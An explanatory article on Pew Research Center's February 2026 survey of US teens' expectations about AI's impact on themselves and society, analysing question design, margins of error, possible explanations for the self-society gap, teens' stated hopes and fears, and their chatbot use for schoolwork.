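# What US Teens Expect AI to Do to Their Lives: Pew Research Center's Report of February 2026

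## What did Pew ask teens about AI and their future?

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 36% of US teenagers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to have a positive impact on them personally over the next 20 years, while 15% expect a negative one. Teens are more evenly divided on AI's impact on society, with 31% expecting it to be positive and 26% negative.

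Colleen McClain, Monica Anderson, Olivia Sidoti and William Bishop of Pew Research Center wrote the report. McClain is a senior researcher, and Anderson directs Pew's research on the internet and technology. Pew is a US research organisation that polls the public and takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. Four outside specialists and two teenage reviewers gave advice on the questionnaire as it was being drafted. One of the specialists was at Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini.

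### One survey, several reports

From 25 September to 9 October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each teen online. It found them through its KnowledgePanel, an online panel that it recruits by random sampling. The results represent US teens who live with their parents.

Pew released the answers in instalments. The first, Faverio and Sidoti's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, appeared on 9 December 2025. It covered the apps teens use and found that 64% of teens use AI chatbots, conversational programs such as ChatGPT. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) published teens' views on banning cellphones in school. The AI report followed on 24 February 2026, and another Pew report, on teens' experiences with social media and their parents' views, followed on 15 April. All of these reports use answers from the same 1,458 teens, so they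 don't independently confirm one another. For example, the 64% figure in both the December and February reports comes from a single measurement.

"Pew's February 2026 survey" could mean either the teen report or a survey of adults that Pew ran that month. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults a similar pair of questions about the next 20 years between 17 and 23 February, finishing the day before the teen report came out. The adults belonged to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of US adults. Their answers, published on 17 June, were gloomier than the teens'. The teens had answered more than four months before the adults, at the start of the 2025 school year.

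### The questions, in order

With each report, Pew publishes a topline, which lists the exact wording of every question and the percentage of people who gave each answer. The topline for the February report has four steps between the first mention of AI and the question asking teens to predict how AI will affect them personally.

1. **A definition.** Pew told every teen that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave as instances "recognizing or generating text or pictures". It then asked how much they had heard or read about AI. Some 58% answered "a lot", 39% "a little" and 2% "nothing at all".
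2. **The society question.** This opened with "Do you think that the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" and closed with "over the next 20 years will be", after which came six possible answers: very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative, very negative, and not sure.
3. **The main reason.** Pew then asked teens who had chosen either of the positive answers to give, in their own words, the main reason they expected a positive impact on society. Those who had chosen either of the negative answers got the same question with "negative" in place of "positive". Teens who had answered "equally positive and negative" or "not sure" skipped this step.
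4. **The personal question.** Pew repeated the society question almost word for word, with "And" at the front and "on you, personally" where "on society" had stood. The six answers were the same.

Pew's definition of AI mentions no products, so one teen may have had a homework chatbot in mind and another driverless cars. Pew did not define "impact" or "society" either. A 13-year-old will be 33 in 20 years and a 17-year-old will be 37, so the personal question covers the end of school, any time at college and their early working life. Pew asked all the teens, including the 2% who had heard nothing about AI, for both forecasts.

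Pew showed some teens the answers in order from "very positive" to "very negative" and showed others the reverse, with "not sure" last for everyone. Survey designers do this because people tend to favour answers near the top of a list, and reversing the list for some respondents lets the two biases offset each other. Each teen saw the same order in both questions, so a difference between that teen's two answers cannot come from a change in order.

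Every teen, however, answered the question about society before the one about themselves. The personal question opens with "And", which would make little sense if it came first. If thinking about society raises or lowers people's view of their own prospects, the size of that effect can't be determined from the data, because all the teens answered in the same order. To measure it, Pew would have had to ask a random half of them the personal question first.

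More than half the teens (824 of 1,458) also had a writing task between the question about AI's effect on society and the one about its effect on their own lives. Pew asked 470 to explain a positive view of the effect on society and 354 to explain a negative one, though 9% of the positive teens and 7% of the negative ones gave no answer. The other 634 went straight to the second question. Writing out why AI will be bad for the country puts a teen in a different frame of mind for that question than just ticking a box does, but it is hard to guess which way this pushes the answer.

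Pew marks where it has left questions out of a topline, and no such mark appears between the definition and the personal question, so no unpublished questions came between them. The published questions about using chatbots, doing schoolwork with them and cheating with them all came later, so they could not have influenced the teens' forecasts.

### What Pew did not ask

Pew asked teens one question about AI's effect on their own lives as a whole. None of the published questions asked them to forecast its effect on their education, career or income, or covered whether they expected to find work or whether AI had changed their college plans. A teen who answered "somewhat negative" may have been thinking of jobs, friendships or the climate, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

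No published question asked teens to explain their forecasts for their own lives. The reasons McClain and colleagues present, from making life easier to taking people's jobs, are all for the effect teens expect AI to have on society. Some teens probably had themselves in mind as they wrote, but the list doesn't establish why 36% expect AI to be good for them personally.

The report's findings on school and work come from other questions. Pew asked teens how much of their schoolwork they currently do with a chatbot's help, for which tasks, how helpful they find it, and how often they think students at their school use chatbots to cheat. On work, it asked whether AI "today" would do better or worse than people whose job it is to do six things, including making a medical diagnosis, driving someone from one place to another and teaching a skill. These answers show what teens think AI can do now,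 which may differ from what they expect it to do to jobs. A teen might think AI is a poor driver now but expect it to replace drivers by 2045, or think it is a good teacher but expect schools to keep hiring people. Some teens also mentioned jobs or schooling unprompted when explaining their view of AI's effect on society.

In the published questions, Pew didn't ask parents to make any forecasts. For the February report, it asked them whether they had heard of chatbots, whether their teen used them, whether they talked with their teen about it, and whether they would be okay with eight specific uses. This was a missed opportunity. Pew surveyed a parent and a teen from each household, so two more questions would have shown whether hopeful teens have hopeful parents.

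The other releases do not fill the gap. Pew Research Center's December topline (2025) covers internet, app and chatbot use, the January one covers cellphone bans, and Pew Research Center's April topline (2026) covers only teens' and parents' answers about social media. Pew may still hold unpublished questions from the survey. Its mark for omitted questions doesn't show whether it does, because Pew also uses that mark for questions it has published in another report.

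### How to read the figures

The topline gives the full spread of answers to the two forecasts, in percentages of all teens:

| Answer | Impact on society | Impact on them personally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 11 | 11 |
| Somewhat positive | 20 | 25 |
| Equally positive and negative | 34 | 32 |
| Somewhat negative | 18 | 12 |
| Very negative | 8 | 3 |
| Not sure | 8 | 17 |
| No answer | * | 0 |

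An asterisk marks a figure above zero but below 0.5%. The society column adds up to 99% because Pew rounds each figure to a whole number.

Pew's headline figures combine the "very" and "somewhat" answers. The 36% of teens who are positive about their own future consist of 11% who chose "very positive" and 25% who chose "somewhat positive". The 15% who are negative consist of 12% who chose "somewhat negative" and 3% who chose "very negative". Combining the answers makes the results easier to follow but hides how strongly teens feel. Here, most chose "somewhat". Because of rounding, a combined figure can also differ by a point from the sum of its printed parts. For example, Faverio and Sidoti put daily Facebook use at 20%, but the three parts in the topline add up to 19%.

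The answer "equally positive and negative" means that a teen expects good and bad effects of about the same weight, not that the teen is undecided. Teens who had no forecast could choose "not sure", and about twice as many did so for themselves (17%) as for society (8%). There was no option for teens who expected AI to make little difference. They had to pick the mixed answer, pick "not sure" or leave the question blank, so the results don't show how many of the 32% who gave the mixed answer about their own lives expected AI to have little effect on them.

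The percentages describe different groups of teens. Pew's topline gives the group before each question, either as "ask all" or as a condition with a number of respondents. Pew asked only teens who had heard of chatbots whether they used one, and 67% of them did. That is 64% of all teens, and Pew prints both figures. But it reports the reasons for teens' forecasts about society only as percentages of those who held each view. A quarter of teens with a negative view name job loss, and since 26% of teens hold that view, this is six or seven in every hundred US teens.

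The margin of error for the full sample is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If Pew had drawn many samples of teens in the same way, about 95 in 100 would have given a result within 3.3 points of the result from surveying all such teens. So the 36% is best read as roughly 33% to 39%. The margin is larger for smaller groups, at 4.5 points for boys and 4.8 for girls.

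A gap between two answers has a wider margin than either answer alone, because chance can push one up while it pushes the other down. For two answers to the same question, written as the fractions p and q, a standard approximation is

6.6 × √(p + q − (p − q)²)

where 6.6 is twice the published margin. On the personal question, with 0.36 and 0.15, this comes to about 4.5 points. The actual gap is 21 points, far too large for the luck of the draw to explain. On the society question, with 0.31 and 0.26, the margin is about 5 points and so is the gap. That is borderline. The survey is good evidence that more teens expect AI to help them than to harm them, and much weaker evidence that hope outweighs worry when they think about society.

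The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling. McClain and colleagues caution in their methodology that question wording and the practical difficulties of running a survey can also introduce error. The fixed question order and the missing "no impact" answer are problems of this kind, and a larger sample would not have fixed them.

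## Why do teens expect AI to be better for them than for society?

Neither hope nor worry about AI is the majority view among US teens. When asked about AI's effect on their own lives, 49% gave a mixed answer or said they were not sure, compared with 42% when asked about its effect on society. Teens are therefore divided on both questions behind the self-society gap, the difference between what people expect AI to do to them and what they expect it to do to society.

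### Less worry, more uncertainty

The table below adds to the two distributions the change from the society question to the personal one, in percentage points.

| Answer | Society | Them personally | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Somewhat positive | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Equally positive and negative | 34 | 32 | −2 |
| Somewhat negative | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Very negative | 8 | 3 | −5 |
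| Not sure | 8 | 17 | +9 |

When teens consider AI's effect on themselves instead of on society, negative answers fall by 11 points, and strongly negative answers fall by more than half. "Not sure" answers rise by 9 points. Positive answers rise by only 5 points, all in "somewhat positive".

Positive answers lead negative ones by 5 points on the society question and by 21 on the personal one. Of that 16-point difference, 11 points come from fewer teens giving negative answers about their own future with AI, and only 5 come from more teens giving positive ones. US adults show a similar gap, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, a chart from its February 2026 survey.

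Teens are more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on society, but how much more depends on how the unsure teens are counted. Without them, the positive share is 43% for themselves and 34% for society, and the negative share is 18% for themselves and 29% for society. The difference in hope is then almost as large as the difference in worry. This assumes that the unsure teens would have split like the others if Pew had pressed them for an answer, and there is no particular reason to think so.

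### What the totals can't show

These changes in totals don't show how individual teens' answers differ between the two questions. Among 100 teens who answer the society question as Pew's sample did, nine worried teens might become unsure when asked about their own lives, while two other worried teens and two with mixed views become hopeful. Alternatively, 11 worried teens might become hopeful, while seven hopeful teens and two with mixed views become unsure. Both cases would produce Pew's personal figures, within a point of rounding, though far more teens go from worried to hopeful in the second.

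The totals imply that at least about 14% of teens gave a different kind of answer to the second question, because the categories that grew gained that much combined. There is no useful maximum, since every teen could in principle have switched. The share who are worried for society but hopeful for themselves, probably the group most people picture when they hear about this gap, could be anywhere from 0% to 26%.

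Neither the report by McClain and colleagues nor the topline from Pew Research Center has a cross-tabulation of the two questions, which would settle the matter by counting the teens who gave each pair of answers. Boys were six points more likely to be positive about themselves than about society, and girls were three points more likely, but the breakdown by gender covers each question separately, so it doesn't show how individual teens combined their answers. "Less worry and more uncertainty" therefore describes teens as a group, and it may be a poor description of any one teen's thinking.

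### Optimism about oneself

The best-known explanation for gaps like this one is unrealistic optimism, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Neil Weinstein. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events, such as owning a home, living past 80 and getting lung cancer, differed from their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought that good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates and that bad events were less likely to. Some of them may have been right, but they could not have been right on average, because the average student's chances are average by definition. By 1998 a bibliography of the subject listed more than 300 articles, according to Kruger and Burrus in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*.

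If teens think about AI this way, they should be more positive and less negative about its effect on themselves than on society, and they are. But Weinstein's reason for calling the students unrealistic doesn't apply to Pew's survey. Weinstein asked about classmates, while Pew asked about society, which includes older workers, the news, courts and the environment as well as other teenagers. A teen can expect AI to fill the news with fakes and to help them become an engineer. Every teen in the country could hold both views without contradiction, so the gap alone doesn't prove that any of them are unrealistic.

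The research on unrealistic optimism has its own critics. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn reused Weinstein's title for a critique, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), which showed that people with no bias can give answers that look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine people who know their own future and who rate their risk on a scale from −3, much lower than the average person's, to +3, much higher. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% circle −1, a little lower than average. The mean answer is

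0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would normally read a mean below zero as optimism, but everyone in this example has answered correctly. The mean is below zero because the scale is too short. For the answers to balance out, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as the number everyone else circles. Small samples add to the problem because they tend to include too few of the unlucky minority. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for such effects and found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chances of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

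Kruger and Burrus report contrary evidence, and one of their measures is closer to Pew's. They asked 50 University of Illinois students to rate, on separate 1-to-7 scales, how likely each of 28 events was to happen to them and to the average person in their class. The students rated good events as more likely for themselves, by 0.85 points for common events and 0.19 for rare ones, and bad events as less likely, by 0.32 points for common events and 0.77 for rare ones. Separate ratings avoid the short comparison scale but are still open to another objection. Harris and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how common rare events are, which can make a group look optimistic even when its members reason well from what they know about themselves.

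On average, the students' optimism was about as large for good events as for bad ones, at roughly half a point. In Pew's survey, by contrast, negative answers moved twice as far as positive ones between the questions about teens' own lives and about society. Optimism also doesn't explain why "not sure" doubled, since an optimistic teen should be confident that things will turn out well. Some of the teens may well be too optimistic about their own lives, but this can't be the whole explanation.

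*Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, who found that people were less unrealistically optimistic when they compared themselves with someone close to them, had no control over the event, or had already been through it. Society is a very distant comparison, which should make the gap in Pew's survey larger. Teens' limited control over AI should make it smaller, since they can decide whether to let a chatbot write an essay but not whether employers replace junior staff. The early studies, as Doliński points out, mostly concerned threats that strike people one at a time, such as heart attacks, but AI could change the lives of a whole population at once.

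A Polish survey tested the idea about distance on AI. For SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* (roughly, "I'm not the one AI will replace"), researchers asked 1,029 adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm people's working or private lives. They gave separate ratings for themselves and those close to them, the average person in their town, the average citizen, and the average person in the world. The rated risk rose at every step, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. Compared with the risk to themselves and those close to them, they rated the risk 1.2 points higher for the town, 2.4 points higher for the country and 3.7 points higher for the world. These figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's, since a small difference in opinion can be enough to move someone from "somewhat negative" to the mixed answer. Still, they suggest that people see AI as only slightly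 riskier for others than for themselves.

### Harm that falls on some people

Part of the gap may arise even if no teen is biased. Suppose 100 teens all believe, correctly, that AI will put ten of them out of work and leave the other 90 unaffected. All 100 could reasonably say that AI's impact on society will be negative. If they knew who the ten were, only those ten would say the same about themselves. If they didn't know, many would choose "not sure". In both cases, fewer teens would give a negative answer about themselves than about society, and in the second case more would be unsure. Pew's survey found both differences.

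Adults show a somewhat similar gap when asked about jobs. In the June and July 2026 survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on employment over the next ten years. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, only 29% said they were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. But another 30% weren't working, so the figure was about 41% among those with jobs. Some of the apparent personal confidence in such polls therefore comes from people to whom the question doesn't apply. Most 13- to 17-year-olds are in a similar position because they don't have careers yet.

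One life is also harder to forecast than a whole country. An insurer can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A 13-year-old who is sure that AI will eliminate office jobs may not know whether they will ever want one. The lack of a "no impact" option probably adds to the number of "not sure" answers, since some teens who expect AI not to affect them will have settled for that answer.

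*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* describes an opposite tendency, egocentric impact perception, which is the belief that outside events affect oneself more than other people. If teens held this belief about AI, they would have given stronger answers about themselves than about society. But only 14% chose "very positive" or "very negative" for themselves, compared with 19% for society.

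Harm that falls on a minority can't explain the five-point rise in positive answers. A benefit that reached only a few people, such as a cure for a rare disease, would lower the positive share on the personal question, just as a harm limited to a few would lower the negative share. For positive answers to rise while negative ones fall, teens would have to expect AI's benefits to be spread more widely than its harms. That would make sense, because the most common reason for hope about society was that AI makes life better or easier, which could be true for nearly everyone, whereas job loss happens to particular people. A teen who expects most people to gain and some to lose their jobs could sensibly give a mixed answer for society and a positive one for themselves.

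### Gloom about the country

The explanations so far concern how teens see themselves, but the gap could equally come from how they see society. Americans have long rated their own prospects above the nation's on matters unrelated to AI. Pew Research Center's *The Optimism Gap Grows* (1997) drew on a November 1996 survey in which 1,204 adults rated their own lives and the country on a scale from 0 to 10, both at the time and as they expected them to be in five years. 55% were optimistic about their own future and 13% were pessimistic, compared with 41% and 33% for the nation's future.

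These answers follow much the same pattern as the teens' answers. When people were asked about themselves rather than the nation, the share of pessimists was 20 points lower and the share of optimists was 14 points higher, so the drop in pessimism was again larger than the rise in optimism. The group in between grew from 26% to 32%. If this general habit explains the AI gap, the same teens should show a similar gap on almost any large topic, such as the economy or the climate. The published questions from Pew's teen survey can't be used to check this.

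Americans haven't always felt better about their own lives than about the country. In the 1950s and early 1960s they felt equally positive about both. By 1996 they rated their own lives about as highly as in the boom years of the 1980s, but rated the nation nearly as low as in bad economic times. A fixed tendency to think well of one's own future can't explain a gap that opens mainly because people's view of the country gets worse. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes the same combination in Europe, where many people who think their country is doing badly are satisfied with and hopeful about their own lives.

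People also rate their present lives above the country's. Optimism about the future explains this less well, as Ritchie points out in *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*. In December 2023 YouGov asked 2,000 US adults to rate 14 aspects of life from terrible to excellent, randomly assigning them to rate their own lives, those of people in their local community or those of people in the country. The share who rated mental health as good or excellent was 42 points higher among people rating their own than among those rating the country's. The gap was 31 points for personal safety and 27 for access to healthcare, but 8 for public transport and only 1 for recreational opportunities. It may matter that people can see buses and parks for themselves but know about strangers' mental health mostly from the news.

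Our World in Data offers two explanations for why people are more optimistic about their own lives than about their country. The news focuses on unusual events and sudden changes, which distorts people's picture of the world beyond their own experience. People also have some control over their own lives but almost none over what happens to their country. If the same holds for AI, both factors would make teens more pessimistic about its effect on society, and the second would also make them more optimistic about its effect on themselves.

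The closest parallel among teenagers is social media. In Pew Research Center (2025), 48% of US teens said it mostly harms others their age, up from 32% in 2022, while 14% said it harmed them. This 34-point gap is three times the one for AI. The newsletter post *New data* suggests that teens may be more worried about their peers because social media is getting worse, or because they are repeating what adults keep telling them about people their age, even if they don't see it in themselves. Teens have heard plenty of warnings about AI too. If they are repeating them, their answers about society should change with the news from year to year, and their answers about themselves should change less. Pew has published only one round of these two questions for teens, so there is no trend yet.

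The word "society" could also bring bigger dangers to mind. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) reports that people who use "we" rather than "I" see AI as more of a threat. The paper's proposed explanation is an expansion of scope. A teen might picture homework when thinking about "me" but unemployment or war when thinking about "us".

### Good experience with chatbots

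Perhaps teens are hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives because it has been useful to them. Of the 766 teens in Pew's survey who had used a chatbot for schoolwork, 47% found it extremely or very helpful, 46% somewhat helpful, and 6% not too helpful. Almost none said it was not at all helpful. Teens can judge directly whether a chatbot explained an algebra problem well, but they have to rely on other people to learn how AI is affecting elections or employment.

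If this explanation is right, teens who use chatbots should be more hopeful about what AI will do for them than teens who don't, and the gap between what they expect for themselves and for society should be wider. Pew could check this because it asked the same teens about their chatbot use and their expectations, but McClain and colleagues did not publish the expectations broken down by chatbot use.

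Good experiences with AI may not explain the gap, because they may raise people's forecasts for society about as much as their forecasts for themselves. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey of adults, 29% of those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected its impact on the United States over the next ten years to be positive, and 29% expected it to be negative. Among those who had not used it, 9% were positive and 54% negative. But the survey may only show that people who dislike AI avoid using it.

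In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 people in the US about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to believe that they would benefit from it more than others would, and that they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. This is the closest to a direct finding of the self-society gap for a single AI product, although it compares people with other people, which Pew's question did not. The gap in perceived skill depended on how much respondents thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew, which weakens the idea that the gap comes from real knowledge. A student may be right that a chatbot helps with homework but wrong to think they are better at using it than their classmates.

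People don't always see themselves as exempt from AI's harms. *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026), a study based on 726 questionnaires about false information produced by AI, found that respondents recognised that they, too, were easily influenced by it. So a person may expect to benefit from a chatbot and still feel vulnerable to some of AI's harms.

### The order of the questions

The fixed question order could have widened or narrowed the gap. Teens were asked about society first and then about themselves, and more than half had a writing task in between. After describing how AI will ruin people's ability to think, a teen may have decided that their own life looked fairly safe by comparison, which would widen the gap. The wording of the second question, with its "And" and its "you, personally", might encourage that contrast. But a teen who had just written about job losses may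 instead have become more worried about their own future, in which case the true gap is wider than the one Pew found.

Two of the studies above show that a gap can appear without a fixed question order. YouGov's respondents each rated only one of the three groups, so no earlier answer could influence them, yet the gaps were large. In a second study, with 101 students, Kruger and Burrus had half rate their own chances first and half rate the median student's first, and the order did not change the pattern of results. Neither study was about AI, and neither included anyone aged 13. Still, order alone seems unlikely to have produced the 11-point fall in negative answers, though a fairly modest order effect could have created the five-point rise in positive answers or hidden a larger rise.

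### Which explanation fits best?

Pew's totals are compatible with all of these explanations, and several could be true at once. When teens are asked about themselves rather than society, the largest changes are a fall in "negative" answers and a rise in "not sure". These changes fit best with the idea that teens expect AI to harm some people but don't know whether they will be among them. Self-flattery, useful chatbots or widely shared benefits could each explain the smaller rise in positive answers.

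Breaking the forecasts down by chatbot use would help test one of these explanations, and varying the question order would help test another. To find out whether teens are unrealistic, Pew would have to ask about something countable. It could ask each teen how likely they are to lose a job to AI by age 35, and what percentage of people their age will. If teens judged both without bias, their two answers would match on average, even if they all thought the job losses were terrible for society. If they put their own risk at 10% on average and their peers' at 30%, they would be too hopeful about themselves, too gloomy about everyone else, or both.

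## What do teens hope for and fear, including at school and at work?

Teens who are positive about AI's effect on society most often say that it will make life better or easier. Those who are negative most often say that people will rely on it too much and lose the ability to think or create for themselves. Teens gave these reasons in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into themes. Pew counted each answer under every theme that applied, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Teens who gave a reason mentioned about 1.3 themes on average.

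### What hopeful teens expect

Pew asked 470 teens with a positive view for their main reason. The right-hand column of the table below shows each share multiplied by 0.31, because 31% of all teens hold a positive view.

| Reason for a positive view | % of positive teens | % of all teens (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes life better or easier | 30 | 9 |
| Good for learning or getting information | 20 | 6 |
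| More efficient or productive | 19 | 6 |
| Good for jobs or work | 8 | 2 |
| Technology is evolving, is the future | 8 | 2 |
| Good for students or schooling | 6 | 2 |
| Better health or health care | 5 | 2 |
| More accurate or smarter | 4 | 1 |
| Helps with creating things | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 5 |
| No answer | 9 | 3 |

Most of these hopes are general. The three largest themes are about convenience, information and speed, and few teens mention work, schooling or health. The themes also overlap. An answer saying that AI will save everyone time could fit under either an easier life or efficiency. "Good for learning" and "good for students" are just as close, and if Pew had merged them, the combined theme could have reached 26%, not far behind the top theme.

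McClain and colleagues quote one boy with a positive view of AI who expected it to multiply people's efficiency and accuracy. He added that anyone who didn't learn to use it would fall behind.

### What worried teens expect

Pew asked the matching question of 354 teens with a negative view. They make up 26% of all teens, so the right-hand column here shows each percentage multiplied by 0.26.

| Reason for a negative view | % of negative teens | % of all teens (approx.) |
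| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance, loss of critical thinking or creativity | 34 | 9 |
| Job loss | 25 | 6–7 |
| Misinformation, can't tell what's real | 13 | 3 |
| Misuse, or AI as a threat | 13 | 3 |
| Loss of the human factor | 6 | 2 |
| Environmental impacts | 6 | 2 |
| Bad for students or schooling | 5 | 1 |
| Harm to human relationships | 2 | under 1 |
| Bad for mental health | 1 | under 1 |
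| Other | 14 | 4 |
| No answer | 7 | 2 |

"It destroys young people's minds and brains," one girl wrote. Another named both leading fears: "It makes people lazy and takes away jobs."

The top category, overreliance, combines separate worries. A teen can fear that people will rely on chatbots for everything without thinking that anyone will become less creative. Pew Research Center's topline gives separate figures for threat and misuse, with 7% of teens who expect AI's impact to be negative seeing AI itself as a threat and 6% expecting people to misuse it. It doesn't break down overreliance, so we don't know how much of the 34% is about critical thinking and how much is about creativity.

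Among the 354 negative teens, overreliance leads job loss by 9 points as a fear, a gap that could be due to chance. Pew doesn't publish a margin of error for this group, but scaling up the full sample's margin gives about 6.7 points (3.3 × √(1,458 ÷ 354)). The margin for a gap between two answers is wider, around 10 points here, or a little less if many teens gave both reasons. Both fears are clearly more common than fears of misinformation and misuse.

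Some teens hope for the same thing that others fear. One boy looked forward to AI answering the hardest questions and wrote, "No need for research!" Another boy complained that people already rely on AI for schoolwork and basic questions. The two may agree about what AI will do and disagree only about whether it is good. Similarly, one girl hopes that AI will take over tasks and leave people more time for what they like, which someone else could see as job loss. Teens' forecasts therefore depend on what they value as well as on what they think will happen.

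### How many teens worry about jobs?

Only 6 or 7% of all teens wrote about job loss, but the share who worry about it is probably much higher. Pew asked for one main reason, so a teen who feared for both people's minds and their jobs may have written only about minds. The question was also about society, so a teen who expects AI to be good for the country but bad for their own career had no reason to mention their career.

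The biggest omission is the 34% of teens who gave a mixed answer. Most of them presumably have some harm in mind, but Pew didn't ask what it was. If they had named job loss as often as the teens who gave a negative answer did, the share of all teens naming it would have risen by 8 or 9 points to about 15%. Hopeful teens may have fears too, but Pew asked them only why they were hopeful.

People also raise an issue less often when they have to think of it themselves. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked Americans which one issue had mattered most in deciding their vote. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% chose the economy when it was one of five listed issues, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. Neither figure is the "true" one, because a list reminds people of things they care about but hadn't thought of, and also steers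 them away from anything that isn't on it. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five issues, compared with 8% of those who had the list.

The share of teens who express concern about lost critical thinking can depend heavily on whether a survey asks about it directly. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) describes a survey by RAND, a US research organisation, that asked students whether using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. The share of high school students who thought so rose from 55% to 65% over 2025 (Education Week, 2026). In Pew's survey in autumn 2025, only about 9% of teens wrote about overreliance, critical thinking or creativity. The questions also differed in scope, since RAND asked about schoolwork and Pew about society over 20 years. Still, Pew's 9% does not mean that the other 91% of teens are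 unconcerned.

When Pew asked adults directly about job losses, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, April 2025). Half of adults also said AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships (Pew Research Center, 2025), while only 2% of the teens with negative views brought up relationships. Teens may be less worried than adults about both, but much of the difference probably comes from the way Pew asked.

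The questionnaire may have influenced teens' answers. Pew warns in its guidance on writing questions that people are much more likely to mention something in an open answer if an earlier question on the topic has raised it. Shortly before they gave their reasons, all the teens had read Pew's definition of AI, which mentions human tasks, text and pictures. Those words could easily have made them think of lost jobs, lost creativity and fake images. A definition that mentioned medical research or electricity use might have produced more answers about health or the environment.

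Open answers are still useful for finding out what comes to mind first. An experiment in Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that, on balance, they reflect the concerns that matter to people. Their main practical drawback is the effort they require. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that more people skip open questions because picking an answer from a list is much easier than writing one. In the teen survey, leaving out those who skipped the question would raise the share citing job loss only from 25% to 27% of teens who were negative about AI.

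Pew's list is a fair guide to the main fears of teens who are already pessimistic, but it doesn't reliably show how many teens overall share each fear.

### Can AI do people's jobs?

The survey's other evidence on work comes from six questions that compare today's AI with people who do a task for a living. Pew put the questions to all the teens, in random order. The answers, in percentages of all teens, were:

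| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a hiring decision | 15 | 14 | 47 | 23 |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 22 | 14 | 38 | 25 |
| Write a song | 21 | 23 | 37 | 19 |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 22 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| Provide customer service | 32 | 18 | 33 | 17 |
| Teach a skill | 34 | 24 | 26 | 16 |

Teaching a skill is the only task at which more teens said AI would do better than people (34%) than said it would do worse (26%). That 8-point lead is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. Customer service was a tie, and more teens said AI would do worse at the other four tasks, with the widest gap for hiring.

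McClain and colleagues conclude that teens generally think AI would do worse than humans. That is true if you compare only the teens who answered "better" with those who answered "worse", but it leaves out those who think AI is about as good. They matter for jobs because an employer may replace a worker with software that is no better but costs less. Half of teens think AI is at least as good as a person at customer service, and 58% think so for teaching a skill. More teens also think AI is at least as good as a person than think it is worse at songwriting (44% to 37%) and driving (42% to 36%). About as many hold each view for diagnosis, and only for hiring do many more teens think AI is worse. There is no task for which most teens think AI is worse.

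Teens were least sure about diagnosis and hiring and most sure about teaching and customer service, perhaps because they have more experience with the last two. Most 13-year-olds have learned something from a screen, and some have probably argued with a company's chatbot, but few have applied for a job. Their scepticism about AI in hiring may also have little to do with its skill. Pew didn't define "better", so a teen could have answered "worse" because it seems unfair for a machine to decide who gets work.

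"Teach a skill" could mean showing someone how to play a guitar chord or edit a video, which is much less than a schoolteacher does in a day. The teaching result therefore doesn't show that a third of teens would rather have a chatbot than their maths teacher.

People's view of how well AI does a task doesn't reliably predict what they expect to happen to the job. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked adults and AI experts about particular occupations. About three quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers over the next 20 years, which people can expect without thinking that a machine is more pleasant to deal with than a cashier. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

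### Using chatbots for schoolwork

Many more teens have used AI at school than have seen it change a workplace. In Pew's survey, 54% of teens had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, including 10% who did all or most of their schoolwork with its help, 21% who did some and 23% who did a little. Another 45% had not used one for schoolwork. Among the 766 teens who had, about one in five used it for all or most of their schoolwork.

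Pew asked about three kinds of help. Of all teens, 48% had used a chatbot to research a topic, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written. Monica Anderson told Fortune (2026) that research was at the high end and editing at the low end, but she was comparing only three tasks. The published list leaves out having a chatbot write an essay from scratch, which is probably closer to what teens have in mind when they write about laziness and lost thinking. Separately, 42% of teens had used a chatbot to summarise an article, book or video, for school or otherwise.

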